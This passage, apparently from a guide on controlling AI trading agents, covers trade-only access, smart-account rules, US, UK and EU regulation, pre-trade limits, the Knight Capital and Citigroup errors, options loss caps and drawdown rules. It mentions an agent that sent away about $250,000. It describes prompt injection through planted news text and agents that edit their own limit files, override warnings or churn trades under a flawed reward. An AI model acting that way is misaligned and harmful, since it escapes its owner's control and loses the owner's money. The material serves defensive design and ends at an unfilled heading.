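Schwab plans to offer outside agents a controlled, information-only connection. Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools* describes this kind of access as excluding both trades and transfers. Schwab could have built a connection that trades but cannot withdraw, as Robinhood did, so security alone doesn't explain the choice. Wurster was also concerned about liability, saying that neither the firm nor the client could control an outside agent and asking who would be liable if something went wrong.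 A trade-only token reduces that problem but doesn't settle who pays for a bad trade.

Banks also have a financial reason to be cautious. Torsten Sløk, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, warned that agents could move household cash from checking accounts paying about 0.1 percent into alternatives paying 3.3 to 5 percent. National Law Review cites an estimate that this could cost banks $47 billion a year. Wells Fargo's chief executive, Charlie Scharf, called the fear "completely overdone" because customers can already move their money online. The threat to deposits explains a ban on transfers better than a ban on trading, although an agent could also use a brokerage customer's idle cash to buy a fund that pays more interest.

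Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, has argued that a person should stay involved when money leaves an account. That principle would allow an agent to trade freely inside an account while the owner approves every withdrawal.

### Crypto wallets that can trade but not pay

Lobstar Wilde, an AI agent that held its own crypto wallet, sent away about $250,000 in February 2026. The agent could make the payment without going through a custodian, and blockchain transfers generally cannot be reversed.

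A *trading-only wallet* uses two private keys. The owner deposits assets with an exchange that runs on a blockchain and uses the main key to register a second key for the agent. The exchange accepts orders signed with the second key but requires the main key for withdrawals. The agent never sees the main key, and the owner can cancel the second key at any time. Like a trade-only API key, this separates trading from withdrawals, but the owner still depends on the exchange's software to hold the assets safely and enforce the withdrawal rule.

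A *smart account* is more flexible. It is a wallet controlled by a program on the blockchain, and the owner can write rules into the program for what a delegate may do. A rule might let the agent's key swap one named token for another on one named exchange, up to $5,000 a day, for 30 days. The blockchain rejects a transaction that breaks the rule, so the owner doesn't need a company to enforce it.

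The rules have to restrict the details of each action as well as which actions the agent can take. The function that exchanges one token for another often lets the sender choose which address receives the proceeds. If the rules leave that address open, the agent can sell the owner's tokens and send the proceeds to someone else, much like a free delivery of securities, in which the account receives no payment. The owner has to set the smart account itself as the receiving address. The rules also have to limit *token approvals*, which let another program take tokens from the wallet later, because an agent that can approve any program can effectively withdraw.

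The rules also need a minimum price. Otherwise the agent could exchange $5,000 of tokens for almost nothing in a transaction that satisfies every other condition. Smart accounts reduce the need to trust a custodian, but they make checking the code more important, because a mistake in the program can defeat all the rules at once and there may be no company to compensate the owner.

Some agents need to make payments, which a smart account can allow within limits. If Lobstar Wilde's wallet had capped payments at $500 a day, the agent could have lost at most $500 that day through transfers. The owner could also restrict payments to named recipients, as with the standing instructions that custodians accept.

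### What regulators have said

FINRA published its 2026 oversight report on 9 December 2025, according to Covington's *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI* (2025). The section on AI agents, FINRA's *GenAI*, warns that agents may act without human approval or go beyond the authority the user intended. It also warns that their reasoning may be hard to trace and that a badly designed reward could lead an agent to harm investors. FINRA suggests firms consider tracking what agents do, restricting their actions and deciding where a person should be involved.

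A trade-only key addresses the risk that an agent exceeds its authority by withdrawing funds, but not the risk of a badly designed reward. An agent could make money for its developer by trading too often while staying within its permissions.

FINRA created no new rules for agents. It says existing rules, such as those on supervision and recordkeeping, apply to AI as they do to any other technology. Those rules clearly cover a broker that uses an agent in its own business, but they are harder to apply when a customer connects an agent that the broker says it does not supervise.

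Members of Congress asked about this gap soon after Robinhood's launch. On 23 June, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent 13 questions to SEC chairman Paul Atkins. They asked whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces the broker's legal duties, and when an agent's developer would have to register as a broker or adviser. They also asked whether the SEC had required or recommended safeguards such as funding limits, order-size limits, trade approval and transaction logs. Another question was about *herding*, a risk that separating trading from custody does not prevent, in which many agents trained on similar data make the same trades at once and destabilize the market.

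The letter asked for answers by 31 July. The personal blog elmerdata.ai had found no public reply by 13 August (*Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, 2026). In October, the director of the SEC's Investment Management Division told advisers not to "wait for regulators to hold your hands" (Jarvis, *SEC Official Tells Advisers Not To Wait For AI Guidance*, 2026). On 23 October the SEC released its examination priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. Inspectors will check whether firms' use of AI fits their existing duties and matches what they tell investors, according to National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities* (2026). These priorities guide inspections and do not create new legal requirements, so they would not force a broker to give agents separate accounts.

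It may take years to settle who must register as an investment adviser when an AI agent trades for customers. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) notes that if an agent's recommendations or trades count as investment advice, the adviser under the law could be the agent's developer, the platform that deploys it or the firm that licenses it to customers. The SEC may end up deciding case by case through enforcement. For now, each of these companies can argue that another is the adviser, and Robinhood's terms leave the customer responsible.

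The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is most concerned about AI agents that start transactions, move money or make investment decisions at speed and scale, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. A company cannot avoid the need for authorization by calling itself a technology provider, and a regulated firm remains responsible for an AI system it buys from others. The FCA also expects firms to work out how to recognize a customer's agent and establish what the customer has allowed it to do. A separate key for each agent would help with both, because the firm could see which agent sent a request and look up its permissions.

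## Setting limits that every order must pass

A trade-only key stops withdrawals but not bad trades. Suppose the agent running the example account tries to buy $200,000 of a stock priced at $150 a share but enters 200,000 as the number of shares. It has ordered $30 million of stock for a $10 million account. To catch mistakes like this, the owner needs *pre-trade limits*, checks that each order must pass before it reaches the market.

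A small program between the agent and the broker can apply the limits. The agent sends each order to the program, which holds the trading key and either forwards the order or rejects it. If the agent holds the key itself, it can go straight to the broker and skip the owner's checks. The broker also runs checks, but it chooses them mainly to protect itself and the market.

### Seven checks on the example account

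The program first checks the order against the owner's list of permitted instruments, here 500 large US companies. This check won't catch an agent that confuses two companies on the list. It must also let the agent sell shares the account already holds in a company that has dropped off the list.

An order-size cap limits the value of one order, here to $200,000, which blocks the $30 million mistake. Many firms also cap the number of shares, or compare the order with the stock's average daily volume, the average number of shares traded in a day. A size cap doesn't catch repeated orders. If an agent sends the same $200,000 order 50 times, each order passes, even though together they total $10 million.

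A price collar rejects orders priced too far from an independent reference price, such as the latest market quote. With a 3 percent collar and a share trading at $150, the program rejects any offer to buy above $154.50, including one priced at $1,500 because of a misplaced decimal point. The agent can still overpay by up to 3 percent, or about $6,000 on a $200,000 order. Orders to trade at whatever price is available have no price to check, so the program should reject them or add a price at the edge of the collar. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, part of its 2026 oversight report, criticizes firms that leave aggressively priced order types out of their price controls.

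An order-rate limit, here 10 new orders a minute, catches software stuck in a loop. A related check rejects apparent duplicates, such as two identical orders a second apart. Neither should apply to cancellations, because an agent that has made a mistake must be able to withdraw its orders quickly. The rate limit doesn't stop an error that unfolds slowly. Within limits of $200,000 an order and 10 orders a minute, an agent can still send $90 million of orders in 45 minutes.

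A position limit caps the total held in one company, long or short. With a limit of $500,000 per company, the program rejects a $200,000 purchase if the account already holds $400,000 of that company's shares. The program must also count unfilled orders. Otherwise, an agent with no position in a company could send five $200,000 orders for its shares at once, and all five would pass. A position limit does not restrict the number of positions, so the agent could still put $500,000 into each of 500 companies, for a total of $250 million.

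The cap on gross exposure addresses this by limiting the total size of all positions. With a $15 million cap, an agent that started with an empty account and kept buying would have to stop after 75 orders, or seven and a half minutes. The example account already has $15 million of positions, so the program would reject the first order that adds to them, and the agent would have to reduce one position before increasing another.

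A cap on gross exposure does not prevent two kinds of loss. The agent could close all its short positions and hold $15 million of shares it has bought, and a 10 percent market fall would then cost $1.5 million. Limiting net exposure to $1 million in either direction would reduce that loss to $100,000. The agent could also buy and sell the same $200,000 of shares over and over. Its exposure would barely change, but it would trade $90 million in 45 minutes and lose $90,000 if trading costs averaged 0.1 percent. A daily cap on the total value traded, say $5 million, would stop this after 25 orders.

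The broker runs the last check, on available capital, to confirm that the account has enough equity to support the order under the margin rules. With a 50 percent initial requirement, $10 million of equity supports $20 million of positions, so the broker would let the agent exceed the owner's cap by $5 million. This check also counts unfilled orders, although WilmerHale's *A Return to Modesty* (2010), a law firm's guide to the US rule, notes that brokers may use reasonable models to discount them, since many never execute. Neither the check nor the margin rules it applies can replace a loss limit.

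### What US law requires of the broker

SEC Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, requires brokers that send orders to US markets to apply several of these checks. Before the SEC adopted it in November 2010, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identity without any checks by the broker, a practice known as *naked access*.

The rule requires a broker to have controls "reasonably designed" to prevent orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a pre-set credit or capital threshold. The broker must also have controls against erroneous orders, meaning those outside appropriate price or size limits and those that look like duplicates. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the release that adopted the rule, adds that brokers must block trading in securities a customer may not trade and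 restrict their systems to authorized people. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so neither a customer nor an AI agent using the customer's account can raise the customer's limits. According to National Law Review, the SEC's staff allow a broker to hand over specific regulatory checks to a customer only if the customer is itself a broker, is better placed to run them and is not trading for its own account. A broker may use independent third-party software, but it remains responsible for the settings. In its 2026 report, FINRA criticizes firms that let an exchange set their financial thresholds without being involved in the decision.

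The rule leaves the thresholds to brokers. A large broker might reasonably set a price collar or capital threshold that is far too loose for a $10 million account, and the account's owner may never learn what it is. Owners can ask the broker to enforce tighter limits on the account, or enforce their own before orders reach the broker. Doing both is safer because the broker's tighter limits still apply if the owner's program has a fault.

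### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about 10 percent of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, about a year after the Market Access Rule took effect, its software sent millions of unintended orders, which cost the firm more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, explains how this happened.

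Knight used a router to split each customer's order into smaller "child" orders and send them to the market. In late July, a technician installed new code on the router's servers but missed one of the eight. That server still had an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight had also moved the code that counted the shares already bought or sold, and had not tested whether Power Peg would still stop once an order was filled. When orders with that setting reached the eighth server, it kept sending child orders after the customers' orders had been filled.

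The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million executions in 45 minutes, covering 397 million shares in 154 companies. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and short about $3.15 billion of others.

A cap on order size would not have helped, because the average execution was only about 100 shares. Knight had a price control that kept orders within 9.5 percent of the best price in the market, but it did not apply to orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had. Knight checked for errors in the systems that handled orders before they reached the router, but the router had too few checks of its own. Comparing the shares leaving the router with the shares customers had ordered would have exposed the fault almost immediately.

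The unwanted trades collected in an account with a $2 million gross position limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the software that sent orders. At the average pace over those 45 minutes, the account would have passed $2 million in about a second. Staff had to notice the problem on a monitoring tool that didn't display the limits, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. While looking for the cause, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which spread the fault to those servers.

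Knight's mistake matters to an owner whose agent uses a broker's execution algorithm. When the algorithm splits up a $200,000 order that the owner's program approved, a fault can make it trade far more than that amount. The gross cap has to apply again at the last step before orders reach the market, and it has to automatically reject orders that exceed it rather than report a breach afterwards.

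### Citigroup, 2022

A *hard block* rejects an order outright, while a *soft block* shows a warning that the trader can override. Citigroup's London broker relied too much on soft blocks, and on 2 May 2022 a trader there sold $1.4 billion of European shares by mistake.

The trader meant to sell $58 million of shares, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), but typed 58 million into the field for units of a share index instead of the field for dollar value. This created a $444 billion basket of orders in 349 companies. The screen should have made the error obvious, but a price feed was down, and the software had used a price of −1 instead of the real price of about $7,684. Multiplying 58 million units by −1 gave −58,000,000, which was the figure the trader expected to see.

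The system then produced 711 warnings in one window, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, counted 65 hard blocks among them in its *Final Notice* (2024). The trader clicked the button that overrode all the soft warnings. The hard blocks removed $248 billion of orders, and the trader clicked OK when a final window asked for confirmation of the remaining $196 billion.

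Another $7 billion dropped out before the rest reached an algorithm designed to sell gradually over the day. Other controls suspended most of the orders as they were executing. The trader noticed the problem and cancelled 14 minutes after entering the basket. By then, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion and a major index of European shares had fallen just over 4 percent. The bank lost $48 million, and the FCA and PRA fined it a total of £61.6 million.

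The FCA concluded that a hard block on the basket's total value would have stopped every order. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but the bank had not extended it to London. The table shows the main controls before and after the error.

| Control | On 2 May 2022 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hard block on the total value of a basket | None | $4 billion |
| Hard block on the value of one company's order | $2 billion | $250 million |
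| Hard block on an order's share of average daily volume | None for this type of order | 95 percent |
| Suspension if the price moves after the order arrives | 15 percent | 5 percent |

Citigroup had loosened the last of these from 5 to 15 percent in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and did not review it until after the error. An owner who loosens a limit for an unusual week should set a date for it to return to normal automatically. Even the new $4 billion basket limit would let through a basket nearly 70 times the size of the one the trader intended. A bank's limits have to allow its largest legitimate trades, but an owner with one account can set limits much closer to what the agent normally does.

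Soft blocks are especially unsuitable for an AI agent. The warning is meant to make a person stop and think, but an agent may treat it as one more step to get past. It could read all 711 warnings in seconds and still override them. If the owner wants to allow some unusual orders, the program should hold them until a person approves, and the agent should be unable to approve them itself.

### The European rules

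MiFID II, the main EU law on financial markets, covers agents through its rules on algorithmic trading. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026), trading can count as algorithmic if a computer determines any aspect of an order beyond where to send it, as an agent does when it picks its own trades.

Investment firms that trade this way must follow the technical standards in RTS 6. These require price collars, maximum order values, maximum order volumes and limits on the number of messages a firm sends to a market. They also require a throttle on repeated executions. After a strategy has traded a set number of times, the firm's system must disable it until a designated employee switches it back on. Such a throttle would have suited Knight's case, because each trade looked ordinary and the only error was the repetition.

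RTS 6 also addresses the gaps that the example account revealed. Firms must count orders toward their limits when they send them, not when they fill. They can let a blocked order through only in exceptional circumstances, after risk staff have verified it and a designated person has authorized it. A firm that gives clients direct electronic access to a market must also check those clients' orders, and only the firm may change the limits.

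On 26 February 2026, the EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), published a briefing for the national authorities that supervise these firms. It covers areas where their practices had diverged, including pre-trade controls, testing and outsourcing, and touches on the use of AI. Deloitte's *Mind the gaps* traces the briefing to a 2024 review of firms' pre-trade controls, which followed the 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets that coincided with Citigroup's sales. The briefing is non-binding, and CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* notes that firms don't have to explain departures from it, but advises treating it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect.

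The European standards specify the required checks in more detail than the US rule does, but both let the firm set the numerical limits. The European standards apply to investment firms, so a person whose agent trades their own savings through an ordinary broker depends on whatever limits that broker sets.

### Why size caps fail for options

An order's size is a reasonable guide to its risk when the agent is buying shares, because a $200,000 purchase can't lose more than $200,000. Size is a less reliable guide when the agent sells options, because the seller takes on an obligation. Someone who sells a *put* must buy the shares at a fixed price, called the strike, if the buyer demands it, however far the market price has fallen.

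*Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) works through a common trade in which an agent sells a put with a $100 strike and buys another with a $95 strike, collecting a net $1 a share. If the share price collapses, the agent has to buy at $100 but can sell at $95, so it loses $5 a share minus the $1 it collected, or $400 on a standard contract for 100 shares. Without the $95 put, it loses $99 a share, or $9,900, if the share price falls to zero.

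A cap on the number of contracts won't distinguish these orders, because the agent sells one contract either way. A cap on the value of the shares it might have to buy won't either, because that value is $10,000 in both cases. For a *call*, which obliges the seller to deliver shares at a fixed price, the loss without protection is unlimited because the share price can keep rising.

The program needs to calculate the largest possible loss on the whole order and reject the order if that loss exceeds a limit. For options held until they expire, this takes only arithmetic. The program should also calculate the largest possible loss on each part of the order separately, because the sale might be filled before the purchase that protects it.

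Few of the systems now available do this. Wang and Saxena reviewed code published by developers, brokers' documentation and research papers, and scored 26 systems that let language models work with options. Of the 22 that can place orders, 10 enforce a pre-trade limit outside the model, and only 4 calculate and enforce a maximum loss. Thirteen of the 26 can incur unbounded losses, including six of the eight interfaces that brokers provide. Four of those thirteen cap order size, but for the reason above, that doesn't help.

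The figure of 10 out of 22 probably overstates how common these limits are. Six of the 10 come from a group of little-used projects that the researchers picked to show a variety of designs. Only 4 of the other 15 systems that can place orders enforce a limit outside the model, and those 15 include every broker interface and every reasonably popular open-source project the researchers found.

The scores are based on each system's code and documents, not on its behavior in use. One person did the initial scoring, language models helped with later additions, and the researchers report no measure of agreement between scorers. They found no public report of an autonomous options agent suffering such a loss. The study is therefore good evidence that many systems would permit a disastrous order, but it offers little evidence of how often one would happen.

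Webull's code contains limits on order value and quantity, but neither of the functions that check option orders uses them. Products from Interactive Brokers and TradeStation require the customer to approve every order, yet both still allow unbounded losses. When a customer is asked to approve the sale of an unprotected put, it looks like a routine trade that brings in money.

A broker's own policy can rule out the worst losses for every agent that trades there. Robinhood's order tool offers no unprotected option sales, according to its documentation, and Alpaca, a broker popular with developers, rejects them for all customers. An agent at either broker can still lose a lot if an option it sold forces it to buy shares that have fallen sharply, but the loss is capped. An owner who doesn't need options can more simply leave them off the list of permitted instruments.

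### Limits written in the prompt

An owner could instead write "never hold more than $15 million of positions" in the agent's prompt. The agent will probably follow the instruction most of the time, but nothing forces it to. The model reads the instruction alongside other text, which might include thousands of words of news and filings. The agent also has to know its current exposure to follow the instruction, and it may have worked that out from its own faulty notes.

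Someone can exploit this by planting text where the agent will read it, a technique called *prompt injection*. A fake news article might contain instructions to ignore the agent's limits. A subtler attack might use only true statements. For example, an article could state that protective options usually expire worthless, and an agent trying to improve its returns might stop buying them. Software that looks for lies or hidden commands would miss this attack. For this reason, Wang and Saxena give a safeguard full credit only if something outside the model enforces it. Lumibot, one of the most popular open-source projects they scored, earned partial credit on 17 of 18 safeguards, mostly because they were instructions to the model or optional settings.

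A limit enforced by code can have the same weakness if the agent can change the code or pass the check by itself. The broker tastytrade requires an agent to submit a trial order before the real one, but because the same agent submits both, this can catch a slip between the two requests but won't stop an agent that has decided on a bad trade. An agent with access to the computer that runs the owner's program might also be able to edit the file that contains its $200,000 cap, which is another reason to keep the agent on a separate machine.

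Telling the agent its limits still helps, because it will then submit fewer orders that break them. When the program rejects an order, it should tell the agent why and keep a record. A run of rejections may be the owner's first sign that the agent is confused or that someone is manipulating it.

### Formally verified checks

Programs that enforce limits can also have bugs. *Formal verification* uses mathematical proof to show that a program or action satisfies a precisely written rule. *Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes applying it to financial agents with Lean 4, a programming language that can check proofs.

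Under this proposal, a firm's compliance staff write their rules in English, such as a ban on trades above 10 percent of the firm's available daily capital. Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, translates the rules into Lean. Whenever the agent tries to trade, other software writes a mathematical statement that the order complies with the rules. The order goes ahead only if Lean can verify a proof of that statement.

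Proof adds little to most of the checks on the example account. One line of ordinary code can compare $30 million with $200,000, and it will reject the order every time. Proof would be more useful for showing that no sequence of orders, fills and cancellations could push gross exposure above $15 million, or that a router could never send more shares than a customer ordered. It covers every combination of events, including rare ones that testing can miss. Rashie's design concentrates on approving individual orders, where proof helps least.

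The paper claims mathematical certainty of compliance but reports no tests of the system on trades. Its speed figure, 5 microseconds a check, comes from Amazon's work on Cedar, a language for access permissions. The paper acknowledges that an attacker might trick the translation step into treating a forbidden action as permitted, and Lean would then approve the order. An accidental mistranslation would have the same effect. Rashie suggests first running the system alongside human reviewers without letting it block anything, which would show how often the translations go wrong.

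The claim that the system "directly satisfies" Rule 15c3-5 is also too strong. Rashie argues that a filter based on a language model can't meet the rule's exclusive control requirement because it might occasionally let a bad order through. But that requirement is about who controls the checks, and a broker could have exclusive control of an unreliable filter. A better objection is that such a filter may not be "reasonably designed" to prevent bad orders.

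A proof is also only as reliable as the numbers it uses. When Citigroup's price feed failed, one of its screens valued a $444 billion basket at −$58 million. Lean could correctly prove that this value is below a $100 million limit. Whether the program uses proofs or ordinary code, it should reject any order whose price is missing, negative or out of date.

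## Deciding how much capital the agent gets and when it loses it

An agent can keep every order inside its limits and still lose money for a year. The owner controls that loss by choosing how much capital the agent trades with and deciding in advance what losses will reduce that amount. Hedge funds with many traders already work this way.

### How multi-manager funds ration capital

A *multi-manager* hedge fund divides its capital among separate trading teams, often called pods. *Multi-Manager Funds*, a guide from the investment consultancy Cambridge Associates, defines such a firm as one that allocates capital to teams based on their anticipated performance, largely regardless of the merit of its other investments. Millennium Management, one of the best known, has $75 billion spread across more than 340 teams, according to Hedgeweek's *Millennium posts rare monthly loss amid index rebalancing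 trades*.

The firm gives a team an *allocation* rather than cash. The allocation lets the team hold positions up to a certain value in accounts the firm controls. The team also gets a *risk budget*, which limits how much its results should swing or how much it may lose. A central risk desk, separate from the teams, monitors all their positions together. Bailey (2025), in *Are we underestimating changes in financial markets?*, a speech he gave as governor of the Bank of England, said that this central management can counter large concentrations across the whole fund, and that the resulting diversification lets these funds borrow heavily from banks.

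Drawdown rules then determine who keeps an allocation. At Millennium, a 5 percent loss can halve a team's buying power and a 7.5 percent loss can get the manager fired, though the firm can make exceptions. eFinancialCareers' *Hedge fund Millennium spells out why zombie portfolio managers exist* notes that Millennium's rivals Citadel and Balyasny are less strict. These thresholds come from press reports, not from Millennium.

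The firm also seems to use discretion both before and after a manager reaches its loss limits. eFinancialCareers describes a manager whose allocation was cut from $2 billion to $1.5 billion, apparently before he had lost the $100 million allowed under a 5 percent rule. In February 2025, two of Millennium's top-performing teams lost around $900 million between them on bets about which shares would enter or leave market indexes. Unless they ran more than $12 billion between them, at least one lost 7.5 percent or more, so the firm may have had to decide whether to make an exception.

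An owner with one AI agent has more reason to stick to fixed rules than a risk desk overseeing human managers. The desk can use what it knows of a manager's history to judge the manager's explanation of a loss. A language-model agent can produce a fluent explanation for any loss, and the owner may be unable to tell whether it is a good one.

The owner should also write down what the percentages apply to. The press reports give losses as a percentage of the assets a manager runs, which may mean total positions rather than equity. In the example account, 5 percent of equity is $500,000, but 5 percent of its $15 million of positions is $750,000.

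### Starting from the loss the owner can bear

*Dynamic Tracking Error and the Total Portfolio Approach* (2026), a paper on how large funds delegate risk, recommends that a fund's board first set the largest loss it could tolerate over any twelve months before clients withdraw or the fund has to sell, and then decide how much risk to delegate to its chief investment officer. The paper approximates the fund's total drawdown with the formula for the volatility of a sum of two parts, which accounts for whether the parts lose money together.

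Suppose the owner of the example account has another $90 million in ordinary investments, which could fall by $18 million in a bad year, and will let the agent lose $1 million. The formula gives a combined loss of √(18² + 1² + 2 × ρ × 18 × 1) million dollars, where ρ is the correlation between the two losses in a crisis. If ρ is zero, the total is $18.03 million, so the agent's loss adds very little. If ρ is 1, the total is $19 million. Correlations measured in calm years are a poor guide to ρ. The paper's example is US government bonds, which cushioned falls in shares for two decades and then fell with them in 2022. The owner should therefore plan to lose the full $1 million in addition to the $18 million.

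For the example account, the owner turns that figure into three rules. The agent stops trading for the day after losing 2 percent, or $200,000. At a 5 percent drawdown, $500,000 below the account's peak, the owner halves its capital. At 10 percent, or $1 million, the owner withdraws the rest.

| Who applies the rule | Early cut | Deeper cut | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millennium, according to press reports | None reported | Buying power halved at 5% | Possible dismissal at 7.5% |
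| Talyxion, an automated crypto system | Positions cut to 80% at 2% | Positions cut to 40% at 4% | Positions closed at 6%, for one day |
| Owner of the example account | Trading stops for the day at a 2% daily loss | Capital halved at 5% | Capital withdrawn at 10% |

The middle row comes from *Talyxion* (2025), whose thresholds came from a search for the values that best balanced losses against gains. Tighter thresholds made the system trade too much, and looser ones failed to contain losses. The chosen values worked best in the test data, but the best ones for the next crash may be different. A one-day pause is also much weaker than a dismissal, because the software can resume trading without anyone deciding that it should.

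The owner's program can enforce the daily rule by rejecting orders that add to a position once the day's loss reaches $200,000, while still accepting orders that reduce one. It should calculate the loss from the broker's records at current market prices. If it counted only completed sales, an agent could avoid the limit by keeping its losing shares.

A 2 percent daily loss would be rare without a fault or a shock. Suppose the account holds 30 positions of $500,000, and each share's price swings by 30 percent a year independently of the others. The account's annual *volatility*, the typical size of its swings, would then be about 8 percent of equity, or $800,000, which corresponds to about $50,000 a day. A 2 percent loss is $200,000, four times the typical daily swing, and would happen about once a century if daily returns followed a bell curve. Real markets produce extreme days far more often,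 but a person should still check the account before the agent resumes trading.

The daily rule cannot guarantee that losses stop at $200,000. A company might announce bad results after the market closes, and its stock might open 50 percent lower the next morning, costing the account $250,000 before anyone can trade much. The rule also never triggers for an agent that loses $190,000 every day, though that agent reaches the 5 percent drawdown on the third day.

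Halving the capital lets the agent's remaining trades move further against it before they lose the same amount. With $7.5 million on each side, the account loses its first $500,000 when its long shares trail its short ones by 6.7 percentage points. If the owner then cuts both sides to $3.75 million, the long shares have to trail by another 13.3 points to lose the next $500,000. The owner could do this by lowering the cap on gross exposure from $15 million to $7.5 million. It is safer to also move half of the remaining $9.5 million to an account the agent cannot use, because this reduces what the agent can lose if the program that enforces the cap fails.

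### What a drawdown rule does to a good agent

A drawdown rule limits losses well but is a poor test of skill. Suppose an agent earns 8 percent a year more than cash with 8 percent volatility, a good record. If its returns follow a bell curve and we ignore interest on its cash, it will reach a 5 percent drawdown after about seven months on average. An agent with no skill and the same volatility will reach it after about five months. The owner of the example account should therefore expect to halve a good agent's capital within its first year or so, and should not conclude from the cut that the agent is bad.

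Trading smaller helps a lot. If the owner caps the account's gross exposure at $7.5 million from the start, its volatility falls to 4 percent. The good agent then takes more than four years on average to reach a 5 percent drawdown, and the unskilled one takes about a year and a half. However, expected profit above cash falls by half, from $800,000 to $400,000 a year.

*The Kelly growth optimal strategy with a stop-loss rule* (2013) notes that most human traders run their books well below their formal risk limits because they also face a stop level, the loss at which they must give up trading. The paper applies the Kelly strategy, which sizes bets to maximize long-run capital growth. If hitting the stop is final, the paper treats only the money above the stop as capital.

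The owner of the example account will withdraw the capital if it falls from $10 million to $9 million, so on this view the agent has a $1 million cushion to invest. Its $15 million of positions are 15 times the cushion. A $500,000 loss cuts the cushion to $500,000, and 15 times that is $7.5 million, which is also the limit under the halving rule. After another $250,000 loss, the same ratio allows only $3.75 million.

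An agent whose positions keep shrinking this way may never hit the stop, but it may never recover its losses either. The paper describes a "dead zone" just above the stop, where a portfolio takes so little risk that it can become almost stuck. After a $750,000 loss, the good agent would have $3.75 million of positions, with an expected return of about $200,000 a year above cash. The owner could set a date, perhaps a year after the first cut, to decide whether to continue.

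Some firms reset the stop periodically, such as every January, which lets a stuck trader take risk again. But a yearly reset lets an agent lose 10 percent every year, and five such years would turn $10 million into $5.9 million. An owner who resets the drawdown should also keep a lifetime loss limit.

The same paper describes hedge fund managers who closed a fund after a steep drawdown and then opened a new one. An AI developer could do something similar by retiring a losing agent and releasing a renamed version with a clean record. The owner should count the old agent's losses as part of the new agent's record unless the new agent is substantially different.

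Drawdown rules can also make markets less stable. Bailey warned that multi-manager funds can make their pods cut positions quickly in a shock, which amplifies price moves. In a Bank of England exercise with more than 50 market participants, calls for more capital could lead to automatic sales at several firms at once. One $10 million account is too small to affect market stability, but a 5 percent drawdown rule shared by thousands of agents could add to the herding that members of Congress asked the SEC about.

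### Why a good record justifies only a slow increase

When an agent does well, the owner will want to give it more money. The usual measure of performance is the *Sharpe ratio*, the return above cash divided by volatility. An agent that earns 8 percent above cash with 8 percent volatility has a Sharpe ratio of 1.

To judge whether the return could be luck, the owner compares it with its margin of error. With 8 percent volatility, the average annual return over T years has a standard error of 8 percent divided by √T. Dividing the return by that error gives a test statistic:

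test statistic ≈ Sharpe ratio × √(years observed)

By convention, a statistic of about 2 means that luck is an unlikely explanation. An agent with a measured ratio of 1 has a statistic of 1 after one year, and an agent with no skill would do at least that well about one time in six. If the measured ratio is still 1 after four years, the statistic is 2 and the chance falls to about one in 44.

| Sharpe ratio | Years to reach 2 |
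|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.4 |

These times are somewhat optimistic. An agent whose true ratio is 1 has an even chance of showing a statistic of 2 after four years, because luck is as likely to lower its measured ratio as to raise it. It needs about eight years for an 80 percent chance. Checking results daily instead of yearly doesn't shorten the wait, because the daily ratio is smaller by enough to offset the extra observations.

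The test also assumes that the owner chose the agent before seeing its results. If none of the more than 150,000 agentic accounts at Robinhood had any skill, about 3,400 would still reach a statistic of 2 by luck. Someone who picks an agent from a leaderboard is mostly choosing among lucky accounts like these.

Agents that mainly buy shares need a stricter comparison than cash, because a rising market lifts all their returns. In one test in *Dynamic Tracking Error and the Total Portfolio Approach*, the manager's active bets had a correlation of 0.93 with the benchmark's shares. Making the bets larger raised both risk and return and left the Sharpe ratio flat. An owner in that position is paying the manager for market exposure that an index fund sells cheaply. The example account has no net market exposure, so cash is a fair comparison.

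Raising capital quickly also puts a large sum at risk before the owner knows much about how the agent performs. Suppose an agent makes 20 percent on $1 million, and the owner then raises its capital to $10 million. The agent next loses 5 percent. Its compounded return over the whole period is still 14 percent, but it made $200,000 and lost $500,000, so the owner is $300,000 worse off. Larger orders also move prices against the buyer, so the agent may not be able to earn the same returns on a large account as on a small one.

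A cautious owner might start the agent with $2.5 million and double that each year, reaching $10 million after two years. Even then, an agent with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1 would have a t-statistic of only about 1.4. The owner would still rely mainly on the loss limits, and should choose an amount they can tolerate losing if the agent turns out to have no skill.

Taking capital away requires less proof than granting it, because an owner who wrongly dismisses a good agent misses some profit, while backing a bad one can lose the capital itself. Hedgeweek's *Millennium cancels Pamalican commitment* reports that Millennium withdrew its money from Pamalican, a Hong Kong hedge fund that it alone had backed, eight months after the fund began trading. A manager with a Sharpe ratio of 1 would have had a t-statistic of about 0.8 by then, far too little to prove skill or its absence.

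Another problem is that few AI agents stay the same for four years. A developer may replace the underlying model every few months, and a new model may trade differently with the same instructions. The owner can treat the old record as weak evidence about the new version, but should cut the agent's capital after a major change and build it up again.

### What live tests of AI traders have found

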